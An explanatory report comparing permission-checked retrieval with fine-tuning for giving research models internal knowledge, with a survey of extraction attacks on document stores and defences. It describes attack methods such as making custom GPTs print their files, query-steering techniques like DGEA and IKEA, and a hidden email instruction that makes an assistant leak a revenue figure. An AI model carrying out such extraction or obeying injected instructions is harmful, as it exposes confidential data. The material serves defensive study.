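# Access-controlled retrieval versus fine-tuning for giving research models internal knowledge

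## Two ways to give a research model internal knowledge

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from text that its developer gathered before a certain date, most of it public. It therefore lacks whatever an organisation has kept private, such as unpublished results, methods, code and records of failed experiments. An organisation that wants a model to help with its research can supply this material in two main ways. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), it keeps the documents in a searchable collection and gives the model the relevant ones for each question. In fine-tuning, it trains the model further on the documents, so that their content becomes part of the model itself. The choice affects how well the model can use the material and who else can extract it.

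The choice is especially pressing for AI companies, because their models now do a good part of their research and need to see much of what the staff see. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its coding agents (models that write and run code over many steps) finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with no human stepping in, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which could explain part of the rise. Anthropic's model, Claude, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, as The Rundown AI's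 *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains.

### Retrieval

A retrieval system searches a document store, an indexed collection of internal documents. To build the store, engineers cut each document into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words. A second, smaller model turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a position in space, so that chunks on similar subjects lie close together. When a user asks a question, the system computes an embedding for it and picks the k nearest chunks, where k might be 5 or 20. It adds those chunks to the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, and the model uses them to write its reply. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into six stages: raw sources, indexing, search, prompt assembly, generation and delivery of the answer.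 An attacker can interfere at several of these stages.

Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that hold what the model has learned. A model that answers a question from a confidential memo therefore retains nothing from the memo after the session ends, and the operator can trace the answer to the passages in the prompt.

Retrieval has known weaknesses. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that chunking separates evidence that belongs together, that the k nearest chunks may not include the relevant one, and that passages compete for limited space in the prompt, where the model may misread them. The paper proposes a rival technique, so it may emphasize these problems. A question such as "why did we give up on this approach?" is hard for retrieval because the answer may be spread across six months of notes, none of which resembles the question.

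### Fine-tuning

*Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper on access control for company AI, defines fine-tuning as continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, task-specific dataset. In this report, the term includes continued pretraining, in which the developer runs the model's original kind of training on raw internal documents.

That training is an exercise in prediction. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a document with tokens x₁, x₂, … and a model with weights θ, the next-token loss is

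L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that in fact came next. Suppose an internal memo states that the best training mixture contains 30% code. If the model gives the token "30" a probability of 1%, that token adds about 4.6 to the loss; at a probability of 50% it adds about 0.7. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which it rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way:

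θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η sets the size of the step. After enough steps "30" becomes a likely continuation for anyone who supplies similar preceding words. Nothing in the weights marks which memo the number came from. Each step shifts a great many weights slightly, and the steps for other documents shift the same weights again.

Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. A variant that needs fewer computing resources trains an adapter, a small set of added weights that an operator can attach to the model or remove. In the common low-rank form, the developer freezes a large weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction needs only about 131,000. Detaching the adapter restores the original model, but an operator cannot detach only what the adapter learned from a single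 document.

Bhatt and colleagues regard retrieval as a complement to fine-tuning, not a replacement. They argue that fine-tuning embeds knowledge of a field more effectively and makes each answer cheaper by shortening prompts. They cite only one case study for the claim about effectiveness, and it concerns agriculture, so it is weak evidence for a conclusion about research labs.

### Facts and know-how

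Whether the advantage is worth having depends on what a lab wants the model to learn. Some research secrets are facts, such as the proportions of web text, code and books in a training set, or the outcome of a failed experiment that a rival would otherwise pay to repeat. Such a fact fits in a sentence and is usually recorded in a particular document. Labs guard this information closely. In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

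Know-how is skill in choosing and carrying out research steps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes its highest level as research taste and judgment, a sense of which problems deserve effort, which findings are sound and when to abandon a line of work. Anthropic thinks people are still better at this, but it has tried to measure how fast models are catching up. It took 129 moments from real working sessions at which a researcher had started on a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another Claude, which could see the rest of the session, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. These figures suggest that models can improve at this kind of judgment, which makes training for it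 attractive, but they don't show that models are better at it than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the researcher had gone wrong.

For most of what agents do at present, facts and code may be enough. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on the company's own staff, finds that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what the company's agents write. Retrieval suits requests to fix a training script or look up an old result. Know-how is harder to retrieve because it is seldom set out in a single document. It shows in the order in which a team ran two hundred experiments and in which results the team chose to disbelieve. A search for the nearest twenty passages will find little of that, whereas training can draw on the whole record. This is the best argument for fine-tuning, and a later section discusses experiments on how far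 it holds.

### Permissions, and a question from Chen

Most organisations already control who reads what. Each file has an access control list (ACL), which names the people and groups who may read it. These lists often follow a need-to-know rule, under which people get only the secrets their current work requires, however senior they are. Because that work changes, the organisation also needs revocation, which means removing access that a person or model already had. An audit trail records who obtained which document, when and through which tool, so that an investigator can establish how far a leak went. AI agents have to work within these controls without a person watching each request. Reuters reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its main internal platform in August.

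A hypothetical lab with seven documents shows how the two designs differ. Two of the documents make up the staff handbook. Three belong to Alpha, a project on training data mixtures, and two belong to Beta, a project on testing models. Ana directs the research, Ben works on Alpha, and Chen works on Beta.

| Documents | Ana | Ben | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook (2) | may read | may read | may read |
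| Alpha (3) | may read | may read | no access |
| Beta (2) | may read | no access | may read |

Chen asks the lab's assistant how much code Alpha puts in its training mixture. The answer, 30%, stands in one Alpha document.

If the assistant uses retrieval with a permission check, the system identifies Chen and searches only the four documents whose access lists include her, so no Alpha passage reaches the prompt. The model may report that it found nothing or guess from public knowledge, but it has no access to the figure. The audit trail records what Chen asked and which handbook or Beta passages she received. When Ben asks the same question, the model reads the Alpha document and answers 30%, with no change to its weights. The system must check permissions before it adds passages to the prompt, as OpenAI's data agent for its own staff does. If it fetched passages from all seven documents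 and only instructed the model to keep Alpha from Chen, a cleverly worded question might get the model to reveal it anyway.

Suppose instead that the lab has fine-tuned the assistant on all seven documents. Chen's question goes straight to the model without a search, so the system has no opportunity to check a document's access list. She may get the right figure, a paraphrase of the paragraph around it, or a wrong figure stated just as confidently. The log will record her question and the reply, but not which document the reply drew on. Bhatt and colleagues point out that such a leak can happen without word-for-word memorisation or bad intent by the user. Output filters help only some of the time, since they cannot detect whether a sentence derives from a document that this user may not read.

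Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose a strict rule that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document it was trained on. Under this rule, only Ana may use the seven-document model. A model for Ben can be trained on five documents, and a model for Chen on four. A single model for all three can be trained only on the handbook, which is probably the least useful material. Giving each person a model trained on everything they may read would take three models even in this tiny lab, and Bhatt and colleagues dismiss a separate model for each employee as far too expensive.

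Bhatt and colleagues argue for a strict rule because scrubbing the training data or filtering the output makes a leak less likely but doesn't guarantee that none will happen. They also cite findings that larger models memorise more. One could object that the rule is stricter than the danger warrants, since a model trained on ten thousand documents will reveal little of most of them. That objection is stronger for a travel policy than for a number that took months of computing to find.

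The designs also differ in how they handle revocation. With retrieval, if Ben moves from Alpha to Beta, an administrator edits five lists, and the answer to his next question draws on the handbook and Beta. He keeps whatever he has already read or copied. With fine-tuned models, the lab can move him from the five-document model to Chen's. But if an outside partner withdraws an Alpha document, the lab can delete it from the store in a moment, whereas it has to retrain every model that was trained on it, this time leaving the document out.

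### Who might take the secrets

Chen represents the mildest adversary, a colleague without clearance who may not even be trying to get restricted information. A permission check stops her if the access lists are correct, but sometimes they aren't. Copied text also doesn't keep the permissions of its source. If Ben pastes the 30% figure into a handbook page, Chen's next search can find it.

Ana would be harder to stop. As an authorised insider she passes every check, and she could have the assistant recite one document after another until she had copied all seven. The lab can protect itself by keeping her list short, limiting how much anyone can fetch in a day, and watching the audit trail for unusual volume. Against a fine-tuned model she would need an extraction attack, which uses queries to make a system output its stored documents or training data. That is slower, and she could not be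 sure the text was genuine. It also leaves a less informative audit trail, because the log would show her questions but no document names. Extraction also works against document stores. Xu and colleagues distinguish attempts to extract one known record from attempts to recover as much as possible of an unknown collection through repeated queries.

An outsider without an account can also steal information through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model reads and then follows as if they came from its user. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. He hides an instruction in the message, perhaps in white letters on a white background, to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. When Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply, it searches her mailbox, finds the figure of $7 million, and suggests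 7 May. Alice notices nothing odd and sends the reply. Checking only Alice's permissions would not have prevented the leak, because she was allowed to see the figure. Bhatt and colleagues would have the system check the permissions of everyone who will receive the output, including Bob. With a fine-tuned model, the secret may already be in the weights, where such a check can't reach it, so they would switch to a general public model whenever an outsider takes part. Research agents that read public papers and code are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Of the 64 works on attacks that Xu and colleagues surveyed, 42 concern planted content, although most of those deal with attacks meant to falsify answers rather than steal information.

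A thief who breaks into the lab's computers can take the weights or the store and bypass the permission checks, because the thief then controls the software. Taking the store gives the thief exact copies of all seven documents. Taking the weights of a model that relied on retrieval gives the thief a capable model but none of the documents. The weights of a fine-tuned model also contain an imprecise version of Alpha and Beta, along with any know-how the model gained in training, which the thief might have struggled to learn by reading. A lab that fine-tunes will usually keep the original documents too, so it has to protect both. A lab that relies on retrieval also has to protect its transcripts, which record the prompts, retrieved text, tool results and model output from sessions with the assistant. Passages from Alpha accumulate in these transcripts, and the original access lists protect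 them there only if someone applies those lists to the transcripts.

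## OpenAI's in-house data agent: retrieval that checks permissions

OpenAI uses retrieval with permission checks for its own staff. Its data agent answers questions in plain English by finding the right tables in the company's data warehouse, writing database queries and explaining the results. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a warehouse of more than 600 petabytes in 70,000 datasets, with over 3,500 users in engineering, product and research. By May 2026 the warehouse held 1,500 petabytes in 90,000 datasets and served about 4,000 people, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*, which draws on an interview with Emma Tang, head of OpenAI's data platform team.

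OpenAI hasn't fine-tuned a model for the agent. Tang told VentureBeat that the agent ran on GPT-5.2, which was also available to outside developers. By May the team had switched to GPT-5.5, and they didn't have to train the new model on the company's data because that data had never been in the agent's weights.

Most of the published examples concern revenue, subscriptions and software performance, so the agent is only a partial guide to handling research secrets. But it searches internal documents as well as tables, and it has to respect different permissions for thousands of people.

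### What the agent searches

The agent's hardest task is picking the right table. Two tables may look almost identical and both have a column of user IDs, but only one includes logged-out visitors. OpenAI gives the agent six layers of context to help it choose. The first covers each table's structure, its links to other tables and the queries people have run on it. The second consists of notes by staff who know the data. For the third, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reads the code that produces a table and describes what the table contains. A daily job merges these three layers into one description per table and computes one embedding for each description.

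The fourth layer, institutional knowledge, most resembles a research lab's document store. It holds Slack messages, Google Docs and Notion pages about topics such as product launches, system failures and internal codenames. OpenAI stores a copy of each file with its embeddings and permissions, and a retrieval service checks the permissions when someone asks a question. This layer can explain things that the tables alone can't. When a user asked why use of connectors (links between ChatGPT and other software) had dipped in December, the agent replied that a logging fault had caused an undercount since 13 November 2025.

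The fifth layer is a memory of earlier corrections. The sixth is the live warehouse, which the agent inspects when a stored description is missing or out of date.

### One question, step by step

Suppose Chen's lab had the same agent, and she asked it how much code Alpha puts in its training mixture. Her request would include her personal access token, a credential that identifies her to the lab's other systems. The agent would search for table descriptions matching the question in meaning or wording. It would also query the document service, which might return handbook and Beta passages but nothing from Alpha. The agent would then add the table descriptions, the permitted passages and any relevant memories to the prompt.

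The model might next write a query for a table of Alpha's training runs. The warehouse would reject the query, which carries Chen's token, because she doesn't have permission to read that table. For a table she could read, the model would check the result, fix any obvious mistake, such as a faulty filter that returned no rows, and try again. Chen would then get an answer with a summary of the assumptions and steps behind it, and links to the results of any queries that had run.

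OpenAI's data agent has no reading rights of its own. It can query only the tables that its user can already query, which OpenAI calls pass-through access. When the user lacks permission, the agent reports that or turns to another dataset that the user may read. Ordinary access-control software, rather than the model, therefore determines what the agent can read. Tang told VentureBeat that agents need more "dumb guardrails", and described two others. The agent works only in private channels or the user's own interface, so colleagues with less access don't see its answers. It can write only to a temporary area that nobody can share and that OpenAI wipes periodically, so it can't copy restricted rows into an open table.

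The design may still reveal some restricted information. A message that Chen lacks permission for a table confirms that the table exists, and she would learn something about the project from a name such as "alpha_code_share_tests". Xu, Suresh and Tang don't say whether the search hides descriptions of tables that the user can't query. If the agent falls back to another dataset, Chen could also get a weaker answer, and she might notice only if she read the listed assumptions. Stored permissions can lag behind changes to the original files. Because the agent acts with all of the user's rights, instructions hidden in a retrieved page could also cause it to misuse them.

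### Filtering before or after the search

OpenAI hasn't said whether its document service drops restricted files before or after searching. A system can search only the chunks the user may read, or search everything and then discard the chunks the user may not read. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide to an open-source permissions system, describes the second approach.

The order affects what the user gets back. Suppose the lab's store has grown to 10,000 chunks, Chen may read 1,000 of them, and the system puts k = 5 chunks in each prompt. When the system ranks all 10,000 by closeness to one of her questions, the first five she may read are at ranks 4, 9, 17, 26 and 38.

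| Method | Ranks of the chunks in Chen's prompt |
|---|---|
| No permission check | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (four of them restricted) |
| Fetch 5, then filter | 4 |
| Fetch 20, then filter | 4, 9, 17 |
| Filter, then fetch 5 | 4, 9, 17, 26, 38 |

Both kinds of filter keep restricted text from the model, but filtering afterwards can leave Chen with very little. OpenSearch's *Filtering vector search results*, the manual for a widely used search engine, contains a warning that this method may return far fewer than k results when the filter is restrictive. The usual remedy is to fetch more candidates. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, express the required increase as an inflation factor:

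λ = ⌈N / Nᵣ⌉

Here N is the number of chunks in the index, Nᵣ is the number that the user's role may read, and the brackets mean rounding up. For Chen, λ is 10, so the system should fetch 50 candidates to fill five places. That is enough only on average. If permissions were unrelated to subject matter, 50 candidates would include fewer than five readable ones about 43% of the time, and fetching 100 would reduce that to about 2%. In practice, permissions follow projects, so when Chen asks about training mixtures, most of the nearest chunks will belong to Alpha and the shortage will be worse than the formula implies.

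Filtering afterwards can also leak a little information through the number of results. If Chen sees that only one of five results passed the filter, she learns that four restricted chunks closely match her question, and by varying the question she could work out what Alpha is studying. A carefully designed system would hide that count.

Filtering first avoids the shortage, but it can make searches slower. A large store usually relies on an approximate index, often a graph that links each embedding to its near neighbours. The search follows these links towards the question's embedding, so it doesn't have to compare the question with every chunk. If Chen may read only a tenth of the chunks, the search has to cover more of the graph to find five that she may read. According to Microsoft's *Add a filter to a vector query in Azure AI Search*, filtering during this traversal finds the most relevant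 permitted results, but highly selective filters require more computation and cause more delay.

A lab could instead build a separate index for each role, containing only what that role may read. Searches would be fast, but the lab would have to store every shared document several times. In *HoneyBee*, Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) found that separate indexes took 27 times as much storage as a single shared index. Their own system, which duplicates only some documents, took 1.4 times as much storage as the shared index and answered up to six times faster than searching that index and filtering the results afterwards. Han and colleagues found that a shared index with a late filter is more efficient for users who may read most of the data. A lab might therefore filter late for Ana, who can read everything, and early for Chen.

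*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) found that permission checks can improve retrieval as well as keep out forbidden material. Liu generated 10,000 synthetic histories of an assistant that talks with several people and keeps one shared memory. Without a permission check, 82% of the prompts contained at least one forbidden item. Filtering either before or after the search kept all forbidden items out. Both methods also placed about 97% of the relevant permitted items among the top five results, compared with 67% without a filter, because forbidden items no longer took up places. The two methods tied in this test because the system fetched 20 candidates and faced at most eight distracting items about other people. In a research lab, the restricted passages on a topic could easily outnumber those that Chen may read, so filtering after the search could miss some permitted passages.

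### Notes made from restricted files

A permission check on the original files doesn't determine who may read notes that a person or model makes from them. OpenAI's agent produces many such notes. When a user corrects it or it learns something useful, it offers to save the lesson, either for that user alone or globally. In one case, a saved note gave the agent the exact text it needed to identify data from a particular experiment.

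Memory can save the agent a lot of time. In one example from OpenAI, the agent was asked how many logged-in people used ChatGPT's image generator each day. It took 1 minute and 22 seconds with memory, but was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds without it. OpenAI chose this single question as an illustration, so it doesn't show the typical gain.

Anthropic (2026) reports stronger evidence, from its own analytics system, that distilled notes are worth having. Letting Claude search thousands of files of old database queries changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point, although the files contained the answer for about 80% of the questions it got wrong. Written guides to the data and to how an analyst would work with it made far more difference, raising Claude's accuracy on the company's tests from at most 21% to consistently above 95%. If that holds for research, a good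 note is often more useful than the files behind it, whether or not the reader is cleared to see those files.

Suppose Ben corrects the agent while working with an Alpha memo, and it offers to save a note that Alpha's current mixture is 30% code. If he saves the note globally, Chen could retrieve it, just as she could find a figure he pasted into the handbook. Xu, Suresh and Tang don't say whether a note inherits its sources' permissions, whether the agent blocks global saving when a source is restricted, or what happens to a note after someone withdraws its source. They also don't mention any scope between personal and global, such as a project team. OpenAI may have such controls but not have described them. The agent does ask before it saves a note, but Ben would have to remember who can't read the memo.

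OpenAI also hasn't said which code Codex may read when it writes the table descriptions, or whether everyone can retrieve them. This may hardly matter for a sales table, but if a description explains how the lab selected its training data, that explanation could itself be secret.

*ClawMMU* (2026), a design for agent memory, records which sources each derived memory came from and allows the memory to be used only where all of those sources may be used. If the owner revokes a source, every memory derived from it becomes invalid. Liu's design likewise restricts a derived item to the people who may see all its sources. A note that combines an Alpha document, open to Ana and Ben, with a Beta document, open to Ana and Chen, would be open only to Ana. Where possible, Liu's system writes a separate note for each audience, and it creates no usable note if it can't trace the sources. An authorised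 person can open a particular note to more people, but that permission doesn't carry over to later notes made from it.

Bhatt and colleagues proposed essentially this rule for fine-tuned models, but it takes less work to apply to notes. A system can split a note by source, or delete it and write a new one in seconds, without retraining. But the rule needs a complete record of sources. If Ben types the 30% figure from memory, the system can't connect it to the memo. Liu's design limits the damage by letting only the people present in that conversation see what he types.

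### Accounts from Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic made nearly the opposite choice for its data agent, which staff use in Slack as Claude Tag. Peng and Zhao (2026), in *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, explain that the agent queries the warehouse through a service account, which belongs to the software and has the same rights whoever is asking. Anyone in a channel with the agent can therefore learn whatever it can read. Anthropic compensates by limiting the account to curated tables and hiding columns of personal data. The data team decides which channels the agent may join, and treats adding it to a channel as granting access to every member. For later audits, each query carries a label with the conversation and, where Slack supplies it, the name of the person who asked.

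With a shared account, everyone in a thread sees the same answer and can correct it, which is why Peng and Zhao recommend shared channels over private messages. This works well for business figures that most employees may see, but badly for need-to-know research, since an agent that served Ben and Chen in one channel could safely read only the handbook. The lab would need a separate agent for each project. Anthropic acknowledges this choice between "one agent or many scoped ones" and notes that agents often perform much better with more context.

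Anthropic also describes an inheritance rule that is missing from OpenAI's account. Once a person classifies a column as personal data, the data catalogue copies the label to every table derived from it, and the warehouse hides the labelled columns from the agent. The rule covers only database columns, not the text a model writes after reading a document. Claude Tag also searches an index of internal documents and discussions, but Peng and Zhao don't say what permissions apply to that index.

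Meta has gone further than OpenAI in helping people who lack permission. Meta (2025) describes agents that suggest less restricted tables, rewrite queries to avoid restricted columns and draft requests for access. Another agent assesses these requests for the data's owner, following written procedures under human oversight. Employees who are only exploring can see small amounts of data, up to a daily limit based on how much they usually access. This limit would slow down an insider like Ana. But Meta's design also lets a language model help decide who sees what, so a mistake by the model could widen someone's access. Meta therefore checks the model's decisions against fixed risk rules and logs them.

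A newer analytics agent from Meta relies heavily on derived notes (Meta, 2026). Language models summarise every query an employee has run, including which tables the person uses and for what. Colleagues can then "clone" that person by asking the agent to answer from their query history. A summary of a researcher's queries on a secret project could reveal the direction of the work even to colleagues who can't open the tables. Meta doesn't explain who may read the summaries or whether they inherit any restrictions.

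Google appears to have published no comparable account of its own practice. Google Cloud advertises company search that respects employees' existing permissions, but that is a product for customers. In 2024 IT World Canada reported on leaked documents about Goose, an employee-only model based on Gemini that was said to incorporate more than two decades of Google's engineering knowledge. That description suggests Goose acquired the knowledge through training rather than retrieval.

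## Extraction attacks on document stores, from custom GPTs to the 2026 benchmark

A permission check controls which passages reach the prompt, but not what the model does with them, and a user can often get the model to repeat them word for word. If the system searches the same documents for everyone, a user who keeps asking can copy a large part of the store.

An early demonstration involved custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI's customers set up with their own instructions and files. The maker of a custom GPT can let strangers ask about the uploaded files without giving them the files. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, tried to extract the files from 25 custom GPTs, picked at random from fields such as law, finance, medicine and cybersecurity. They asked each GPT to suggest questions about its field, then used those questions to trigger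 searches and told the GPT to print what each search returned. All 25 printed text from their files, 17 on the first query and the other eight on the second. A query yielded about 750 words on average.

The researchers also measured how much of a store they could rebuild with 100 queries. They tried to recover the first Harry Potter novel, which has 77,000 words, from a custom GPT that held all seven, and got 41.73% of it. They recovered 3.22% of a 1,569,000-word collection of recent Wikipedia articles from a GPT they had built themselves.

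The attack recovered similar amounts of text from the two stores, about 32,100 words of the novel and about 50,500 words of Wikipedia (47,000 using the rounded figure of 3% in the paper's abstract). That is about 320 new words per query for the novel and 505 for Wikipedia. The percentage recovered was far higher for the novel because the Wikipedia store was 20 times larger.

### How much a query can yield

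An attacker who only sees the system's answers can't get more text than the system puts in its prompts:

W ≤ Q × k × c

Here W is the number of words extracted, Q the number of queries, k the number of chunks per prompt and c the number of words per chunk. With five 300-word chunks in each prompt, 100 queries yield at most 150,000 words, however large the store is.

Attacks fall short of this ceiling partly because searches return the same chunks again. Take the hypothetical lab's enlarged store, with N = 10,000 chunks and k = 5. If every query drew five chunks at random, the expected share of the store recovered would be

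1 − (1 − k/N)^Q

After 1,000 queries, an attacker can have extracted at most 50% of the store, and random drawing would give 39%. After 2,000 queries, the maximum is 100% and random drawing would give 63%. Random drawing would need about 6,000 queries to reach 95%. An attacker would do much worse than random drawing by repeatedly asking similar questions, but can do better by learning from earlier answers.

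A model may also refuse to repeat what it has retrieved. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, ran six known attacks with 200 queries each. They found that the share of the ceiling an attacker obtains is roughly the share of fetched chunks that are new, times the share of queries on which the model repeats the retrieved text. They tested an attack named Pirates of the RAG on a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers, 88.4% of the fetched chunks were new and the model repeated text on 100% of queries, and the attack obtained 88.3% of the ceiling. With DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 75.4% and 12%, and the attack obtained 6.8% of the ceiling. But a rival attack obtained 64.4% from the same DeepSeek system, so resistance to one attack is weak evidence of safety.

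### Steering the search and getting the text repeated

An attack query usually has two parts. One steers the search towards documents the attacker hasn't seen, and the other gets the model to repeat whatever the search found.

Because the search returns the chunks nearest to the query, the attacker needs queries that reach many different parts of the store. Random sentences do this to some extent. More elaborate methods use the stolen text as a guide. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) starts from a passage already extracted and replaces its words step by step, using an embedding model on the attacker's computer, until the result is far from earlier queries. The altered passage is often gibberish, but it works as a search query. Against five systems with 1,000 documents each, the method took between 208 and 997 queries to recover half the store, and in the best case it recovered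 96.9% in 1,000 queries.

An attacker who wants the retrieved text repeated relies on the model to follow instructions. The retrieved passages sit in the same prompt as the user's question, so an instruction to repeat earlier text applies to them too. Qi, Zhang and colleagues found that training four models to follow instructions raised the overlap between their output and the retrieved text by an average of 66 points on a 100-point scale. Larger models also copied more accurately. Zhang and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.58) between a model's score on a test of instruction-following and its tendency to leak. Newer, more capable models are still vulnerable. Pirates of the RAG obtained 83.2% of the ceiling on the Enron emails when GPT-5.1 wrote the answers.

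### The 2026 benchmark

Results from different papers are hard to compare because each team chose its own documents, models and measures. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, by Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), therefore tested six attacks under the same conditions. It was presented at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2026. The main document stores contained medical questions and answers, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and an encyclopedia of Pokémon. The team searched them with three embedding models of different sizes (MiniLM, GTE-base and BGE-large) and used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to write the answers. By the time of the conference, all four answer-writing models were well behind the best available.

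The benchmark scores the search and the copying separately. The search score is the number of distinct documents fetched divided by the total number fetched, so an attack that never fetches the same document twice scores 100%. The table shows the average search score across the four stores. "Varied queries" means the researchers modified the attack so that each query also had to differ from earlier ones.

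| Attack | How it steers the search | No defence | No defence, varied queries | Relevance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandText | random sentences from a language model | 11.7% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| RandToken | random strings of tokens | 20.3% | 25.1% | 11.2% |
| IKEA | ordinary-looking questions on related topics | 24.5% | 35.5% | 31.3% |
| CopyBreak | new topics, alternating with guesses at the text around stolen passages | 26.5% | 27.7% | 22.4% |
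| RandEmb | text fitted to randomly chosen embeddings | 56.9% | 71.8% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | text fitted to embeddings far from stolen passages | 60.9% | 67.2% | 24.0% |

DGEA did best without a defence, but it works well only if the attacker uses the same embedding model as the store. An outsider would have to guess that model, whereas an employee may know it, so the high figure is more relevant to a research lab than to a public chatbot.

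The relevance threshold in the last column, one of the benchmark's four defences, discards any chunk whose similarity to the query falls below a set value, even if it is among the k nearest. This hurts RandEmb and DGEA most, because their strange queries aren't very close to anything in the store. IKEA's score rose, probably because the filter removed repeated or irrelevant documents from the total, so the rise doesn't mean that IKEA obtained more. A threshold of 0.5 or higher stopped nearly every attack but also made the system miss much of what honest users were looking for.

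Another defence, which the benchmark calls query block, uses a language model to reject queries that look like extraction attempts before the search runs. It stopped most queries that contained an explicit instruction to copy, but had no effect on IKEA, which doesn't use one. Zhang and colleagues tested their own filter of this kind on a collection of financial documents, where it cut all six known attacks to 2% of the ceiling or less. But when they disguised the copying as a step in an ordinary task, the best attack reached 59.6% with the filter still on. A second filter, which blocked answers that overlapped too much with the source, reduced the leak to at most 30%.

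The other two defences concern how the model writes its answer. With system block, the operator tells the model not to reveal raw or private text. This reduced copying in most of the benchmark's tests, with IKEA again the exception. The effect seems to depend heavily on the model and the wording. When Qi, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a one-sentence instruction not to repeat its context, the share of text they could reconstruct fell only from 88.9% to 87.6%.

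With the summary defence, the operator tells the model to summarise the retrieved documents and include only what the question requires. In an additional test on Vietnamese medical records, this instruction cut the word-for-word overlap between the answers and the retrieved text from 99% to 13% for DGEA, and from 100% to 4% for RandToken. On Chinese records, DGEA's overlap fell from 53% to 21%.

These figures are encouraging for a publisher who wants to protect the wording of a book, but less so for a research lab, because a summary of the Alpha memo can leave out every original sentence and still state that the mixture contains 30% code. The same objection applies to SAGE, which rewrites the whole store in advance to remove the original wording. SAGE is designed to preserve the meaning of the documents, which is what a lab wants to keep secret. Qi, Sahu and colleagues found it more effective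 than either summaries or system block on the two smaller stores they tried it on, but they estimated that rewriting the 517,000 Enron emails would cost $6,097 and take more than ten days.

### Attacks that look like ordinary use

IKEA, the attack described in *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), resembles what a curious colleague might do. It assumes the attacker knows only the general topic of the store. A language model lists concepts related to that topic and writes a natural question about one of them. If the system refuses or gives an irrelevant answer, the attack avoids similar concepts. If the answer is useful, the attack picks a new concept that is related to the answer but as far as possible from the previous question. It continues in that direction until the answers become repetitive, then starts again elsewhere.

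Wang and colleagues ran 256 questions against each of five document stores. Each answer drew on four documents, so an attack could retrieve at most 1,024. The IKEA attack retrieved between 58% and 87% of that maximum. A combination of filters on incoming queries reduced three rival attacks to zero, but IKEA still retrieved between 56% and 88%. These percentages can overstate how much of a store was extracted. For a medical dataset with 112,000 records, 87% of the maximum is about 890 documents, or less than 1% of the store. For the much smaller Pokémon dataset, 61% of the maximum is about half the store.

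An attack can also fetch a document without revealing everything in it. The answers IKEA extracted shared little wording with the originals, though they were often close in meaning. To test how useful the stolen knowledge was, Wang and colleagues built a substitute system from the answers to 512 questions about Pokémon. It got 43% of multiple-choice questions right, while the original system scored 94% in a separate test. That is a large gap for a thief who wants a working copy, but a few accurate paraphrases may be enough to show which approaches a lab has abandoned.

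IKEA also did much worse when other researchers tested it. It scored only 24.5% on the benchmark's search measure, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests it fetched about 15% of the possible number of new chunks from a scientific dataset but more than 60% from a financial one. The results evidently depend heavily on what the store contains, so Wang and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to what would happen at a particular lab.

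*Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic way to attack with natural questions. The attacker keeps a map of what they have learned, such as which software faults have which causes and fixes. If the map shows a fix for two faults but not for a third, the attacker asks about the missing fix next. In 1,000 queries, the method reached an average of 66.8% of a store's documents, and 84.4% in the best case. As with IKEA, this counts every document the system retrieved, whether or not its contents appeared in the answer. Coşğun and colleagues tested the same method and found that it recovered at most 1% of the documents in close to their original wording. In a research lab, questions about such gaps would be hard to tell from good scientific questions.

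*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the explicit instruction to copy and tries to waste fewer queries. It borrows from active learning, in which a system chooses each new example based on how much it is likely to learn from it. After each answer, ALDEN extracts keywords from the stolen text and groups them into topics to update its estimate of what the store contains. It gradually lowers the weight of topics it has asked about often. It then picks several topics that are far apart, drafts a question about each, and sends the one that best combines relevance with novelty.

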